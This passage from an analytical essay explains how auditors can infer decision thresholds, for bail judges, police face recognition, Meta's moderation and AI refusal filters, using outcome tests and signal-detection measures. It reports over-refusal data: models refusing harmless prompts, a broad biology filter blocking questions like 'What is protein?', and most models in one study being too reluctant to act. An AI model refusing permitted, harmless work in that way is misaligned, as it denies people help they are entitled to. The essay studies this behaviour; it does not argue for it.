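and the only solution is h = 80% and f = 5%. The auditor has recovered the filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate without seeing a single request that it let through. The base rates must be 10% and 2%, and the bell-curve model then gives a probability threshold of 23% in the first region and 5% in the second. The thresholds differ because the same score is weaker evidence of harm where harm is rarer. This would also undermine Shea's method for such a filter, since anything that changed the mix of requests would change the probability threshold too.

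However, the calculation is sensitive to the assumption that the filter performs equally well in both regions. If the filter actually catches 75% of harmful requests in the second region and blocks 6% of harmless ones there, an auditor who assumes equal performance will estimate the first region's threshold at just over 50% instead of 23%. Choosing more similar regions makes equal performance more plausible, but if their base rates are also equal, the two equations become identical and have no single solution. Pierson and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to run placebo tests on stop decisions, because groups defined by month were too similar for the model to work.

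An auditor with the operator's logs would do better to follow Jung and colleagues. A filter's only inputs are the text and whatever else the operator gives it, so complete logs contain everything that influenced the decision, whereas records of a police stop never do. Reviewers can also judge a sample of the requests the filter allowed, so the auditor doesn't have to guess their risk from the blocked ones.

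## Finding the cases nearest the threshold

Decision rates and success rates mix borderline cases with obvious ones, so the threshold test needs assumptions about how risk varies. An auditor who could pick out the borderline cases wouldn't need those assumptions. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least a 70% chance of repaying. About 70% of the borrowers it only just accepted will repay, however many safer borrowers it also has. The success rate among borderline cases therefore equals the probability threshold. Comparing that rate between groups avoids the problem of inframarginality, but records seldom show which cases were borderline.

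### Strict and lenient judges

One way to find the cases nearest the threshold is to study courts that assign cases to judges at random. Every judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so if one judge releases more people before trial than another, the difference comes from the judges. The people whom a lenient judge would release and a strict judge would detain are the ones near the threshold. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used this design to study bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia and concluded that judges were biased against Black defendants.

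Some invented numbers show how the calculation works. Two judges each receive 1,000 white defendants and 1,000 Black defendants at random.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 600 releases, 90 rearrests (15%) | 500 releases, 90 rearrests (18%) |
| Lenient judge | 700 releases, 140 rearrests (20%) | 600 releases, 120 rearrests (20%) |
| Difference | 100 releases, 50 rearrests (50%) | 100 releases, 30 rearrests (30%) |

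In the bottom row, the additional white defendants whom the lenient judge released had a 50% chance of rearrest, while the additional Black defendants had a 30% chance. This suggests that Black defendants had to pose a lower risk to be released. An ordinary outcome test would instead find that the strict judge favoured Black defendants and that the lenient judge treated both groups alike.

The subtraction works only if the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, plus some others. Econometricians call this monotonicity. Suppose instead that the lenient judge releases 150 white defendants whom the strict judge would detain, but detains 50 whom the strict judge would release. Suppose also that police would have rearrested five of those 50 if they had been released. The totals in the table would be the same, but the 150 would account for 55 rearrests, a rate of 37% instead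 of the 50% given by the subtraction.

Comparing two judges also gives only an average over everyone between their cut-offs. If a court has many judges who differ slightly in leniency, an auditor can compare those with the closest cut-offs and get closer to a single threshold.

### What a difference at the margin means

Even a perfect measurement of marginal outcomes may not reveal whether a judge is biased. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, model a judge who releases a defendant when

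E[Δ | W] ≤ c + β.

Here Δ is the misconduct that releasing the defendant would cause, W is what the judge knows, c is the expected harm from detaining the defendant, and β is any extra leniency the judge shows because of race. If c is the same for everybody and the judge predicts misconduct accurately, a racial difference in marginal outcomes must come from β. But c may vary, because some defendants lose a job or have their family life disrupted when they are detained.

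Suppose a judge releases people with jobs if their risk is below 40% and people without jobs if it is below 20%, regardless of race, and half of each racial group has a job. Suppose also that three-quarters of the white defendants near a cut-off are near the 40% one, but only a quarter of the Black defendants near a cut-off are. The average risk near the cut-offs is then 35% for white defendants and 25% for Black defendants. The test would indicate bias against Black defendants, even though the judge ignored race.

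Canay and colleagues prove that factors like this can also hide real bias, or make a judge who is biased against one group seem biased against the other. Random assignment doesn't help, because it identifies the marginal outcomes but not the reasons for them. They criticize Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's approach in particular on these grounds. The test is valid if the cut-off varies only by judge and race, and not with anything else the auditor can't see. That is a strong assumption about bail judges, but it has consequences that an auditor can check against the data.

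Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a narrower reading. Hull defines racial bias as a departure from accurate prediction of a mandated outcome, the one the decision-maker is supposed to consider. Marginal tests can then reject the claim that a judge accurately ranks defendants by their risk of that outcome, whatever information the judge has. The judge in the employment example fails this standard by releasing someone with a job and a 35% risk while detaining someone without a job and a 25% risk. The dispute is therefore partly about whether judges may consider anything except risk, which can't be determined from the data.

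Auditing an AI filter is easier in this respect because the operator's policy line supplies the mandated outcome, and a filter with a single cut-off can't adjust for individual circumstances. But operators may set different cut-offs for different kinds of harm, and an auditor who pooled requests about biological weapons with insults could repeat the mistake in the employment example. Comparing languages within one policy area at a time is safer.

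Algorithms raise another problem because an institution fixes the rule in advance and people can respond to it. *Outcome Tests for Policies* (Lee, Pai and Vohra, 2021) distinguishes such rules from decisions made case by case. A state trooper who has already stopped a car can't change what is in it, so an unbiased trooper considers only the chance of finding contraband. A police chief who sets a search policy can also deter people from carrying contraband.

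Suppose ten more searches of drivers in group A would find contraband twice and deter nobody, while ten more in group B would find it once and deter one other driver from carrying it. A police chief who values deterring an offence as much as detecting one would get the same benefit from searching either group. But the marginal success rates would be 20% and 10%, so the usual test would indicate bias against group B even though the chief has none.

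Lee and colleagues name automated loan decisions and résumé screening as rules of this kind. Their corrected test requires an estimate of how much each group's behaviour changes when the threshold moves, and they accept that this would be hard to obtain. The problem is probably small for chatbot refusals, which hardly deter anyone, but it could matter for spam. Either way, the uncorrected test correctly shows that group B faces a lower threshold, but it can't show whether prejudice or deterrence is the reason.

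### One score, different probabilities

An algorithm can also hold two groups to different probability thresholds by accident if its scores are miscalibrated (too high or too low) for one of them, as in the comparison of English and Tamil. The face-recognition system that British police use to identify suspects from photographs is a well-documented example.

Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and an algorithm made by the company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The algorithm gives each comparison a similarity score and can return only those above a cut-off as possible matches, which officers then check. A false alarm is a match to the wrong person in the database, usually someone of the same ethnicity and gender as the person in the submitted picture. This harms the wrongly matched person, who may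 become a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm for the government (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody images divided equally among six groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

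| | Correct match found, cut-off 0.85 | Correct match found, cut-off 0.80 | False match for an absent person, cut-off 0.85 | False match for an absent person, cut-off 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 98.0% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 95.3% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Asian women | 98.8% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| White women | 96.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
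| White men | 97.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An auditor can treat the matches that scored between 0.80 and 0.85 as the marginal cases. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches for Black women, half of whom are in the database. Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 7 correct matches and about 44 false ones, so about 14% of the added matches are correct. In 1,000 similar searches for white women, it adds 9 correct matches and less than one false one, so over 90% are correct. The same score threshold therefore amounts to a very different probability threshold for each group.

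These percentages depend on the assumption that half the people are in the database, and they come from a small sample with only 60 Black women. The 9.9% figure has a standard error of 2.6 points. Still, the gap between white people and the other two ethnic groups at a cut-off of 0.80 is far too large to be due to chance.

A stricter cut-off removes this disparity but creates a different one. At 0.90, the algorithm made no false matches, and it found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

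### Comparing before and after a change

Usually, no stricter or more lenient decision-maker handles a random share of an AI system's cases. But the operator may change the system's threshold, and an auditor can then compare its decisions before and after the change.

Suppose a platform removes 100 posts a day with a success rate of 80%, so 80 of the removals are correct. It raises its threshold and now removes 60 posts a day with a success rate of 90%, so 54 are correct. The platform has dropped 40 removals, of which 26 (80 − 54) had been correct. The success rate of the dropped removals was therefore 65%. In general, if N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of removals before and after the change, and s₁ and s₂ are the success rates, it is

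(N₁s₁ − N₂s₂) / (N₁ − N₂).

The dropped posts lie between the two cut-offs. If the chance of a violation rises with the score, the old probability threshold was at most 65% and the new one is at least 65%. By the cost formula, the platform now behaves as if a false alarm were at least 1.9 times as bad as a miss. An auditor who knew only the new success rate could conclude only that the new threshold was at most 90%. The method doesn't need outcomes for posts the platform left up, and an auditor can repeat it for each language to compare thresholds.

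Three things have to stay the same for this to work:

- **The inputs.** If users also posted 10% less of everything, the old threshold would have produced only 90 removals, 72 of them correct. The platform would then have dropped 30 removals, of which 18 (60%) were correct.
- **The policy line.** If the platform now permits some insults that it used to ban, the two success rates measure compliance with different rules.
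- **The classifier.** A retrained classifier removes some posts that the old one would have left up, so the 60 removals are no longer a subset of the 100. This is the same failure as a lenient judge who detains people a strict judge would release.

Operators often change several of these at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026.

The calculation also magnifies small errors in the success rates. If each rate in the example could be wrong by one percentage point, the result could be anywhere from 61% to 69%. A smaller change in the threshold would isolate cases closer to it, but their success rate would be less certain. If removals fell only from 100 to 90 while the success rate rose from 80% to 82%, the dropped removals would have a success rate of 62%, and the same one-point errors could put that rate anywhere from 43% to 81%.

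An operator can solve most of these problems by applying the old threshold to a random half of its traffic and the new one to the other half. That recreates the random assignment of judges, because both halves contain the same mix of posts from the same week.

### The police threshold that went up and came down

British police chiefs made a fairly clean threshold change to their face-recognition system in 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) describes the change, drawing on internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's police forces. The chiefs learned in September that the system more often suggested wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. Forces complained of getting fewer leads,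 and the council reversed the decision the following month.

The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The algorithm and the definition of a correct match presumably stayed the same. But there are no published success rates for either period, so an auditor can't calculate how many of the 42 possible matches lost per 100 searches were correct, or tell whether forces lost many useful leads or mostly pictures of the wrong people.

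The laboratory's error rates can't fill this gap. On its test images overall, even raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.90 would have removed the matches from at most 33 searches in 100. The results of real searches must therefore differ, unless the police started from a cut-off below 0.70. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a lookalike. The police's pictures are also worse. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an inspection which found that officers had submitted blurred images and images with several faces. A blurred picture can lower the score of a correct match, so a higher cut-off may remove more correct matches from police searches than it did in the test.

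Wilding and Boffey report that the government and the council refused to disclose the current cut-off, but an outsider can narrow it down. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's findings, when the person was in the database, the algorithm returned the correct match in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting used by police". The laboratory measured this rate as 97.4% at a cut-off of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police were apparently using a cut-off of about 0.80 or lower. At those cut-offs, the false-match rate in the test was about 10% or more for Black women and about 0.1% or more for white women.

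More recent figures also suggest that the stricter setting has not returned. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, the inspectors reported 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which produced at least one possible match. The number of searches is close to the Home Office's figure of 25,000 a month. But the rise from 56% to 74% doesn't necessarily mean that the police lowered the cut-off further, since better pictures or a larger database could have the same effect.

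A chief constable sets the cut-off for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against the need to find true matches, according to an official answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Few outsiders could question that balance. The government received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), but the data-protection regulator learned of the bias only in late 2025. The regulator's deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

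### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published success rates, but it changed much more than its thresholds. In January 2025 it said it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that, leaving aside large spam attacks, one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies a success rate of 80% to 90%. Meta then raised the thresholds of its automated systems. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

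The before-and-after calculation needs the change in total removals as well as the change in mistakes, because a platform that removed 75% fewer posts at the same success rate would also make 75% fewer mistakes. Suppose Meta had started with 100 removals in the United States, 15 of them mistaken, and halved the mistakes to 7.5. If total removals fell to 90, then 25% of the dropped removals had been correct, but if they fell to 60, then 81% had been correct. Meta reports that removals fell across a range of policy areas, but it doesn't give a count for the United States to compare with the fall in mistakes.

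Even with that count, the calculation would not isolate the thresholds. In the same months, Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on user reports. It had also loosened some of its rules, including those on immigration and gender. A post that stayed up in March 2025 but would have come down in December 2024 might have scored below a new cut-off or might no longer have broken the rules.

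Meta also publishes prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to violating content. A higher threshold should increase both the success rate and prevalence. This is hard to test, as the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show.

| Period | Overall success rate | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
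| Late 2024 | 80–90% (rough estimate) | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | Not published | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Not published | Higher | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | Over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| October–December 2025 | Little changed, except during a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
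| April–June 2026 | About 91% on Facebook, about 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The increase in the second quarter of 2025 is the best evidence here of a threshold effect, because Meta attributes it to the changes that reduced mistakes. Later movements are much less informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contains the first global success rates, but by then new training and review procedures had changed what reviewers counted as violent content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug very briefly more than doubled false positives at the end of 2025.

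The latest figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), suggest that the classifiers improved as well. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to large language models that caught content its older systems had missed. The overall success rate remained at about 91%. A lower threshold would also have reduced prevalence, but normally with more mistakes. However, the success rate covers all kinds of content together, so fewer mistakes elsewhere could hide an increase in mistakes about nudity.

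The success rates also have limits. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. The sample covers most removals and includes decisions by both people and machines, so a 91% success rate combines the results of many different thresholds. The higher success rates in Meta's European reports cover only automated moderation, so an auditor who compared the two series could mistake a difference in coverage for a change in the threshold.

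Meta could answer the question directly because it knows the old and new cut-offs for each classifier. Its reviewers could use one version of the rules to label a random sample of the posts that scored between the two cut-offs. The share that broke the rules would show whether the posts the company had decided to leave up were mostly violations, and an auditor wouldn't need to compare quarters.

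## Measuring refusal thresholds with test prompts

An auditor without access to an operator's logs can still test a system by sending it prompts that people have already labelled safe or unsafe and counting how many of each kind it refuses. The auditor sees what happens to every prompt, so this method avoids the problem of selective labels. But the auditor chooses the prompts, which may not resemble what real users send, and the operator may disagree with the labels.

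### From refusal counts to d' and c

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) and OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) therefore measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest combines 250 safe prompts that touch on sensitive matters with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, is harmless, but the word "kill" might trigger a crude filter.

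Let H be the share of unsafe prompts that a system refuses and FA the share of safe prompts that it refuses. Signal-detection theory turns these two rates into discriminability and the criterion:

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.64 and z(5%) is −1.64. The criterion is zero when the system makes both kinds of error at the same rate. It is negative when the system leans towards refusing and positive when it leans towards answering.

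Suppose system A refuses 95% of unsafe prompts and 20% of safe ones, while system B refuses 80% and 5%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 95% | 80% |
| Safe prompts refused | 20% | 5% |
| d' | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| c | −0.40 | +0.40 |
| Probability threshold if 10% of traffic is harmful | 4% | 23% |
| Probability threshold if 1% of traffic is harmful | 0.4% | 2.7% |

On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, both systems are right 87.5% of the time. They distinguish safe from unsafe prompts equally well and differ only in how readily they refuse. They are the loose and middle settings of the invented filter from the first section.

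The last two rows of the table require one more step. In the bell-curve model, requests exactly at the cut-off are e^(d' × c) times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, or about 2.7 times for system B. If 10% of real traffic is harmful, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 9 overall and 2.7 to 9 at the cut-off, a probability of 23%.

Test prompts don't reveal the base rate of harmful requests, so they can't establish either system's cost ratio. System B treats a miss as about three times as bad as a false alarm if 10% of requests are harmful, and about 36 times as bad if 1% are. But if both systems handle the same traffic, the auditor can still compare them, because system A's cost ratio is about seven times system B's at either base rate. These estimates assume that each system separates harmful from harmless requests about as well in real traffic as in the test,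 which is doubtful if researchers chose the prompts for their difficulty.

The criterion c alone is a poor way to compare systems with different d'. The invented filter had the same probability threshold, 23%, in its first and third languages, but its d' was 2.5 in the first and 1.5 in the third, which gives a c of +0.40 in the first and +0.67 in the third. An auditor comparing the two criteria would conclude that the filter was more reluctant to block in the third language, whereas the outcome test suggested that it was more eager. In this model, the product d' × c stays the same whenever the base rate and the probability threshold do, so it is the better number to compare.

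### What a system prompt changes

Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth measured how these instructions affect refusals. They wrote 72 system prompts of eight kinds, with instructions such as putting safety first, answering directly, asking about unclear requests, or offering safe alternatives. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases. They tested 13 models, ten of them with the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every system prompt.

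The instructions changed the models' criterion (c) more than their sensitivity (d'). The kind of system prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d'. The explicitness of the wording accounted for 19% and 1%, respectively. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing unsafe requests than when told to answer directly, with an average c of 0.30 under the first instruction and 0.55 under the second. At these averages, a model with a typical d' of about 2.4 would refuse 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the first instruction, and 74% and 4% under the second.

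An operator can therefore shift a model's refusal threshold with a sentence or two, without retraining it. An auditor who tests the bare model through a developer interface may learn roughly how well it distinguishes safe from unsafe requests but misjudge how readily a product built on it refuses. Differences between models were still much larger than differences between prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested one instruction at a time, whereas a real product combines many.

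Their results for three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are much weaker because cost limited each model to 28 to 30 requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. To avoid infinite values, the standard calculation adds 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each request total. A model that handled all 28 requests correctly in one pass would then have a d' of 3.57 and a c of +0.19. If it answered a single unsafe request, its d' would drop to 2.95 and its c would rise to +0.51, a larger change in c than the one between the two instructions above.

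Repeating the requests under many system prompts averages out some of the randomness in the replies, but the test still includes only eight unsafe requests. The reported d' values (4.08 for Gemini, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Claude) therefore do not reliably rank the models. The main finding, that the effect on c exceeded the effect on d', is better supported because it also held among the ten fully tested models alone.

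### Why the criterion depends on the test

The criterion measures where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between typical safe and typical unsafe prompts. A different set of prompts has a different midpoint, so the same system can look cautious on one benchmark and permissive on another. Suppose a system gives each prompt a danger score and refuses everything above 5, and the scores of safe and unsafe prompts each have a spread of 1.

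| Benchmark | Average score, safe prompts | Average score, unsafe prompts | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 3 | 7 | 98% | 2% | 4.0 | 0 |
| Safe prompts that sound dangerous | 4.5 | 7 | 98% | 31% | 2.5 | −0.75 |
| Unsafe prompts that sound innocent | 3 | 5.5 | 69% | 2% | 2.5 | +0.75 |

The estimated refusal threshold depends on how difficult the safe and unsafe prompts are. Over-refusal benchmarks deliberately collect safe prompts that sound dangerous, so they make systems look more likely to refuse than ordinary traffic would. The ratio of safe to unsafe prompts doesn't affect the estimate, because the hit rate (H) is calculated only from unsafe prompts and the false-alarm rate (FA) only from safe ones.

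Dong and colleagues (October 2026) tried to solve the problem with a scale of evidence that has a fixed zero. They didn't study refusals. Their questions describe a physical situation and a tool, and ask whether using the tool is wise. The state of the situation is a whole number v, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by a known amount m. The evidence for acting is

ΔU = |v| − |v + m|,

which is how much closer to the goal the tool brings the situation. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a very dry room (v = −2) scores +2. In a dangerously wet room (v = +3) it scores −2. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero, for every model and every question.

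They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of questions each model answered yes to at each score. The curve's steepness measures sensitivity, which corresponds to d', and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the criterion. The criterion was above zero for 18 of the 21 models for which they could determine it in their main analysis, so most of these models were too reluctant to act.

This scale gives different models a common zero, but a single model's criterion can still vary between tasks. A model's criterion on the physical questions barely predicted its criterion on three of four other benchmarks about when to act. It correlated moderately with the criterion on the fourth, but that correlation depended on three models. A chatbot's readiness to refuse questions about drugs therefore may not predict its readiness to refuse questions about hacking.

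Changes in c carried over to other benchmarks much better than its absolute level did. When Dong and colleagues trained four models to act more readily on the physical questions, they also became readier to act on six other benchmarks, in all 23 pairs of model and benchmark that the researchers could score. An auditor who repeats a fixed set of prompts each month can therefore put more trust in a shift in c than in its absolute value.

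A model may also seem cautious partly because it favors a particular word. Dong and colleagues rephrased their questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that a preference for the word "no" accounted for most of the apparent reluctance to act in four of 16 models. The same preference could mislead an auditor who measures refusals with yes-or-no test prompts.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, took a step towards a similar scale for harmful requests by writing 300 requests at five levels of harm. The models refused 0.3% of the requests at the third level ("borderline") and 57% at the fourth ("likely harmful"), so the typical cut-off lay around the fourth. But the levels are one researcher's judgement, and no formula like ΔU marks where harm begins, so an auditor can only set the scale's zero point at the line drawn in the operator's policy.

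Gondil also reports that hardly any request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and takes this as a sign that models switch sharply from answering to refusing. The design largely guarantees this result, because each request came in three wordings, and three replies can only produce refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. An auditor has to repeat each request many more times to find the ones nearest a chatbot's threshold.

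### Unequal spreads and disputed labels

The formulas for d' and c assume that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts have the same standard deviation. If they don't, a change in the threshold alone will look partly like a change in discriminability. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for safe prompts and 1.5 for unsafe ones, and the average scores are 2.5 apart. With a high threshold for refusal, the system refuses 63% of unsafe prompts and 2% of safe ones, which gives a d' of 2.3. With a lower threshold, it refuses 91% and 31%, which gives a d' of 1.8, even though the system is no worse at telling the prompts apart.

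Unequal spreads of this kind could explain some of the small effects on d' that Gupta and Tanwisuth found. Instructions to answer directly gave the highest c and also a higher d' than instructions to ask about unclear requests or to rely on evidence. The unequal spreads would produce that pattern even if the instructions changed only the threshold.

An auditor can check the assumption by measuring a system at several thresholds and plotting z(H) against z(FA). If the bell-curve model holds, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the spread of the safe scores divided by the spread of the unsafe scores. In the example, the slope is two-thirds. Different system prompts could supply the thresholds, provided they don't change discriminability. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal spreads when they drew their curves, so those curves can't be used to test that assumption.

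The benchmark's labels can distort the estimates more. Suppose that system B's operator wants it to refuse 10% of the prompts that the benchmark counts as safe, and that it refuses these at the same 80% rate as other prompts it is meant to refuse. The measured false-alarm rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5% instead of 5%. The measured d' falls from 2.49 to 1.99 and c falls from +0.40 to +0.15. The auditor will conclude that the system is less accurate and more inclined to refuse than it is, when the benchmark and the operator only disagree about which prompts it should refuse.

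The auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal, because chatbots often decline part of a request and help with the rest. Gondil, who asked models to predict their own refusals, counted these partial refusals as refusals in the main analysis. When only complete refusals counted, the accuracy of GPT-5.2's predictions fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Accuracy hardly changed for Llama 3.1 405B, which seldom refuses in part.

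Gupta and Tanwisuth used the stricter rule, counting a reply that declined a harmful request but offered something safer as a non-refusal, and so as a miss. Suppose a model declines 95% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, and offers an alternative in a third of the unsafe cases it declines. Counting every decline gives a d' of 3.3 and a c of 0. Counting only flat refusals gives a d' of 2.0 and a c of +0.65, so the model appears less cautious only because it offered alternatives.

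Sorting the replies is error-prone. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted them with a small language model that was given only the reply, not the request. A human rater who checked 105 replies agreed with the final labels on 69% of them. Most disagreements were about offers of safe help. Many of these don't affect d' or c, because the automated label was another kind of non-refusal, but six of the 27 replies that the rater called safe help were labeled refusals.

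### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic has publicly explained why it set a low threshold for Claude Fable 5, which operators rarely do. The model launched on June 9, 2026 with separate classifiers that screen requests. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic writes that it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

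Anthropic's reasoning follows the cost formula. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and such people can disguise their requests as ordinary research. The company expected many false alarms and accepted them because a miss could be catastrophic. It also wanted to avoid delaying the release. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months to develop, and a broad one let everyone who didn't work on biology use the model in the meantime. The launch setting therefore reflects the drawbacks of delay as well as the harm from misses and false alarms.

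The day after Fable launched, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got a response from a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer by the time Understanding AI published the article, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The operator can adjust a filter like this at any time, so an auditor should record the date of every prompt.

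Overall fallback rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic put the average at under 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8% of its tasks. These figures are compatible because one counts sessions and the other counts tasks, and the tests contain far more science than ordinary use does.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gives a better estimate. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA among the tests that refusals affected most. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when the weaker model answered the refused questions and at 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

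If both scores come from the same run, the 37.62-point difference between them comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and the weaker model answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself.

The range is narrow only because the weaker model gets most of these questions right. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which covers the model's September successor, includes a harder test, SRE Bench. The score there was 22.90% with fallbacks and 10.69% without, so by the same reasoning, the share of refused tasks could be anywhere between 12% and 89%. Vals AI also published the actual share, which was 74%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the models did well, the range is 6% to 21%, and the actual share was 9%.

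If exam questions are harmless, the GPQA result is a false-alarm rate of about 40%. It can't be converted into a criterion, because GPQA contains no questions that the filter should block. If the filter caught 99% of truly dangerous requests, c would be about −1.0 and d' about 2.6. If it caught 90%, they would be about −0.5 and 1.5. The result applies to both biology and chemistry, since the filter covered both.

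*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned report from June 2026, tested Fable 5 with 120 multiple-choice questions on eight subjects. The safety filter blocked 43 of them. The report's main finding is that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology (15 of 15 questions against 11 of 15). The difference may be real, but the test is too small to establish it. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.10). The questions were also the first 15 on each subject, not a random sample.

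### What the August update shows

The August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. It changed both the rules and the classifier, so the before-and-after calculation from the previous section doesn't apply, but the 85% figure may still be evidence about the launch setting.

According to Anthropic, the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and "dual-use" ones (research that could serve good or bad ends). Suppose it catches nearly all such requests that the old filter caught, and that the 85% drop compares the same traffic before and after. Then every 100 fallbacks at launch have become 15, which include nearly all the ones Anthropic wanted. The success rate at launch was at most about 15%, even if blocking dual-use research counts as a success. Because the success rate is an upper limit on the threshold, the filter behaved as if a miss were at least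 about six times as bad as a false alarm. The true ratio may well be far higher.

This argument depends on what the 85% refers to. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the limit no longer holds. If half of the launch fallbacks were such benign requests and the other half dual-use research, the total would have fallen by only about 43%, and the success rate at launch would have been 50%. An auditor would need the counts behind the percentage to know which description is right.

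### A low threshold or a wide policy line?

The filter might block a biology question because it acts on very weak evidence of danger, or because the operator's rules cover the question. Anthropic's diagram of the filter shows both the harmful and dual-use requests that the company wants to block and a "safety margin" of very likely benign requests that it blocks out of caution. Blocking dual-use requests is a matter of policy, while the width of the margin reflects the threshold.

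On this account, the two kinds of block have different causes. Anthropic calls blocks on everyday health and educational questions false positives, so its rules didn't forbid those questions, and the cause must be a low threshold or a crude classifier. It describes virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, and still diverts requests in those fields to a weaker model after the update. Those diversions result from a broad policy, so a more accurate classifier would still divert a virologist's requests.

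Even so, "What is protein?" is a strange question for a danger detector to flag at any cut-off, because it is among the least dangerous questions about biology. The error would make sense if the launch classifier had mostly learned to recognise biology. Its score would then depend more on a request's topic than on its danger, and even an ordinary cut-off would block nearly everything in the field. Anthropic describes the classifier as very broad, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

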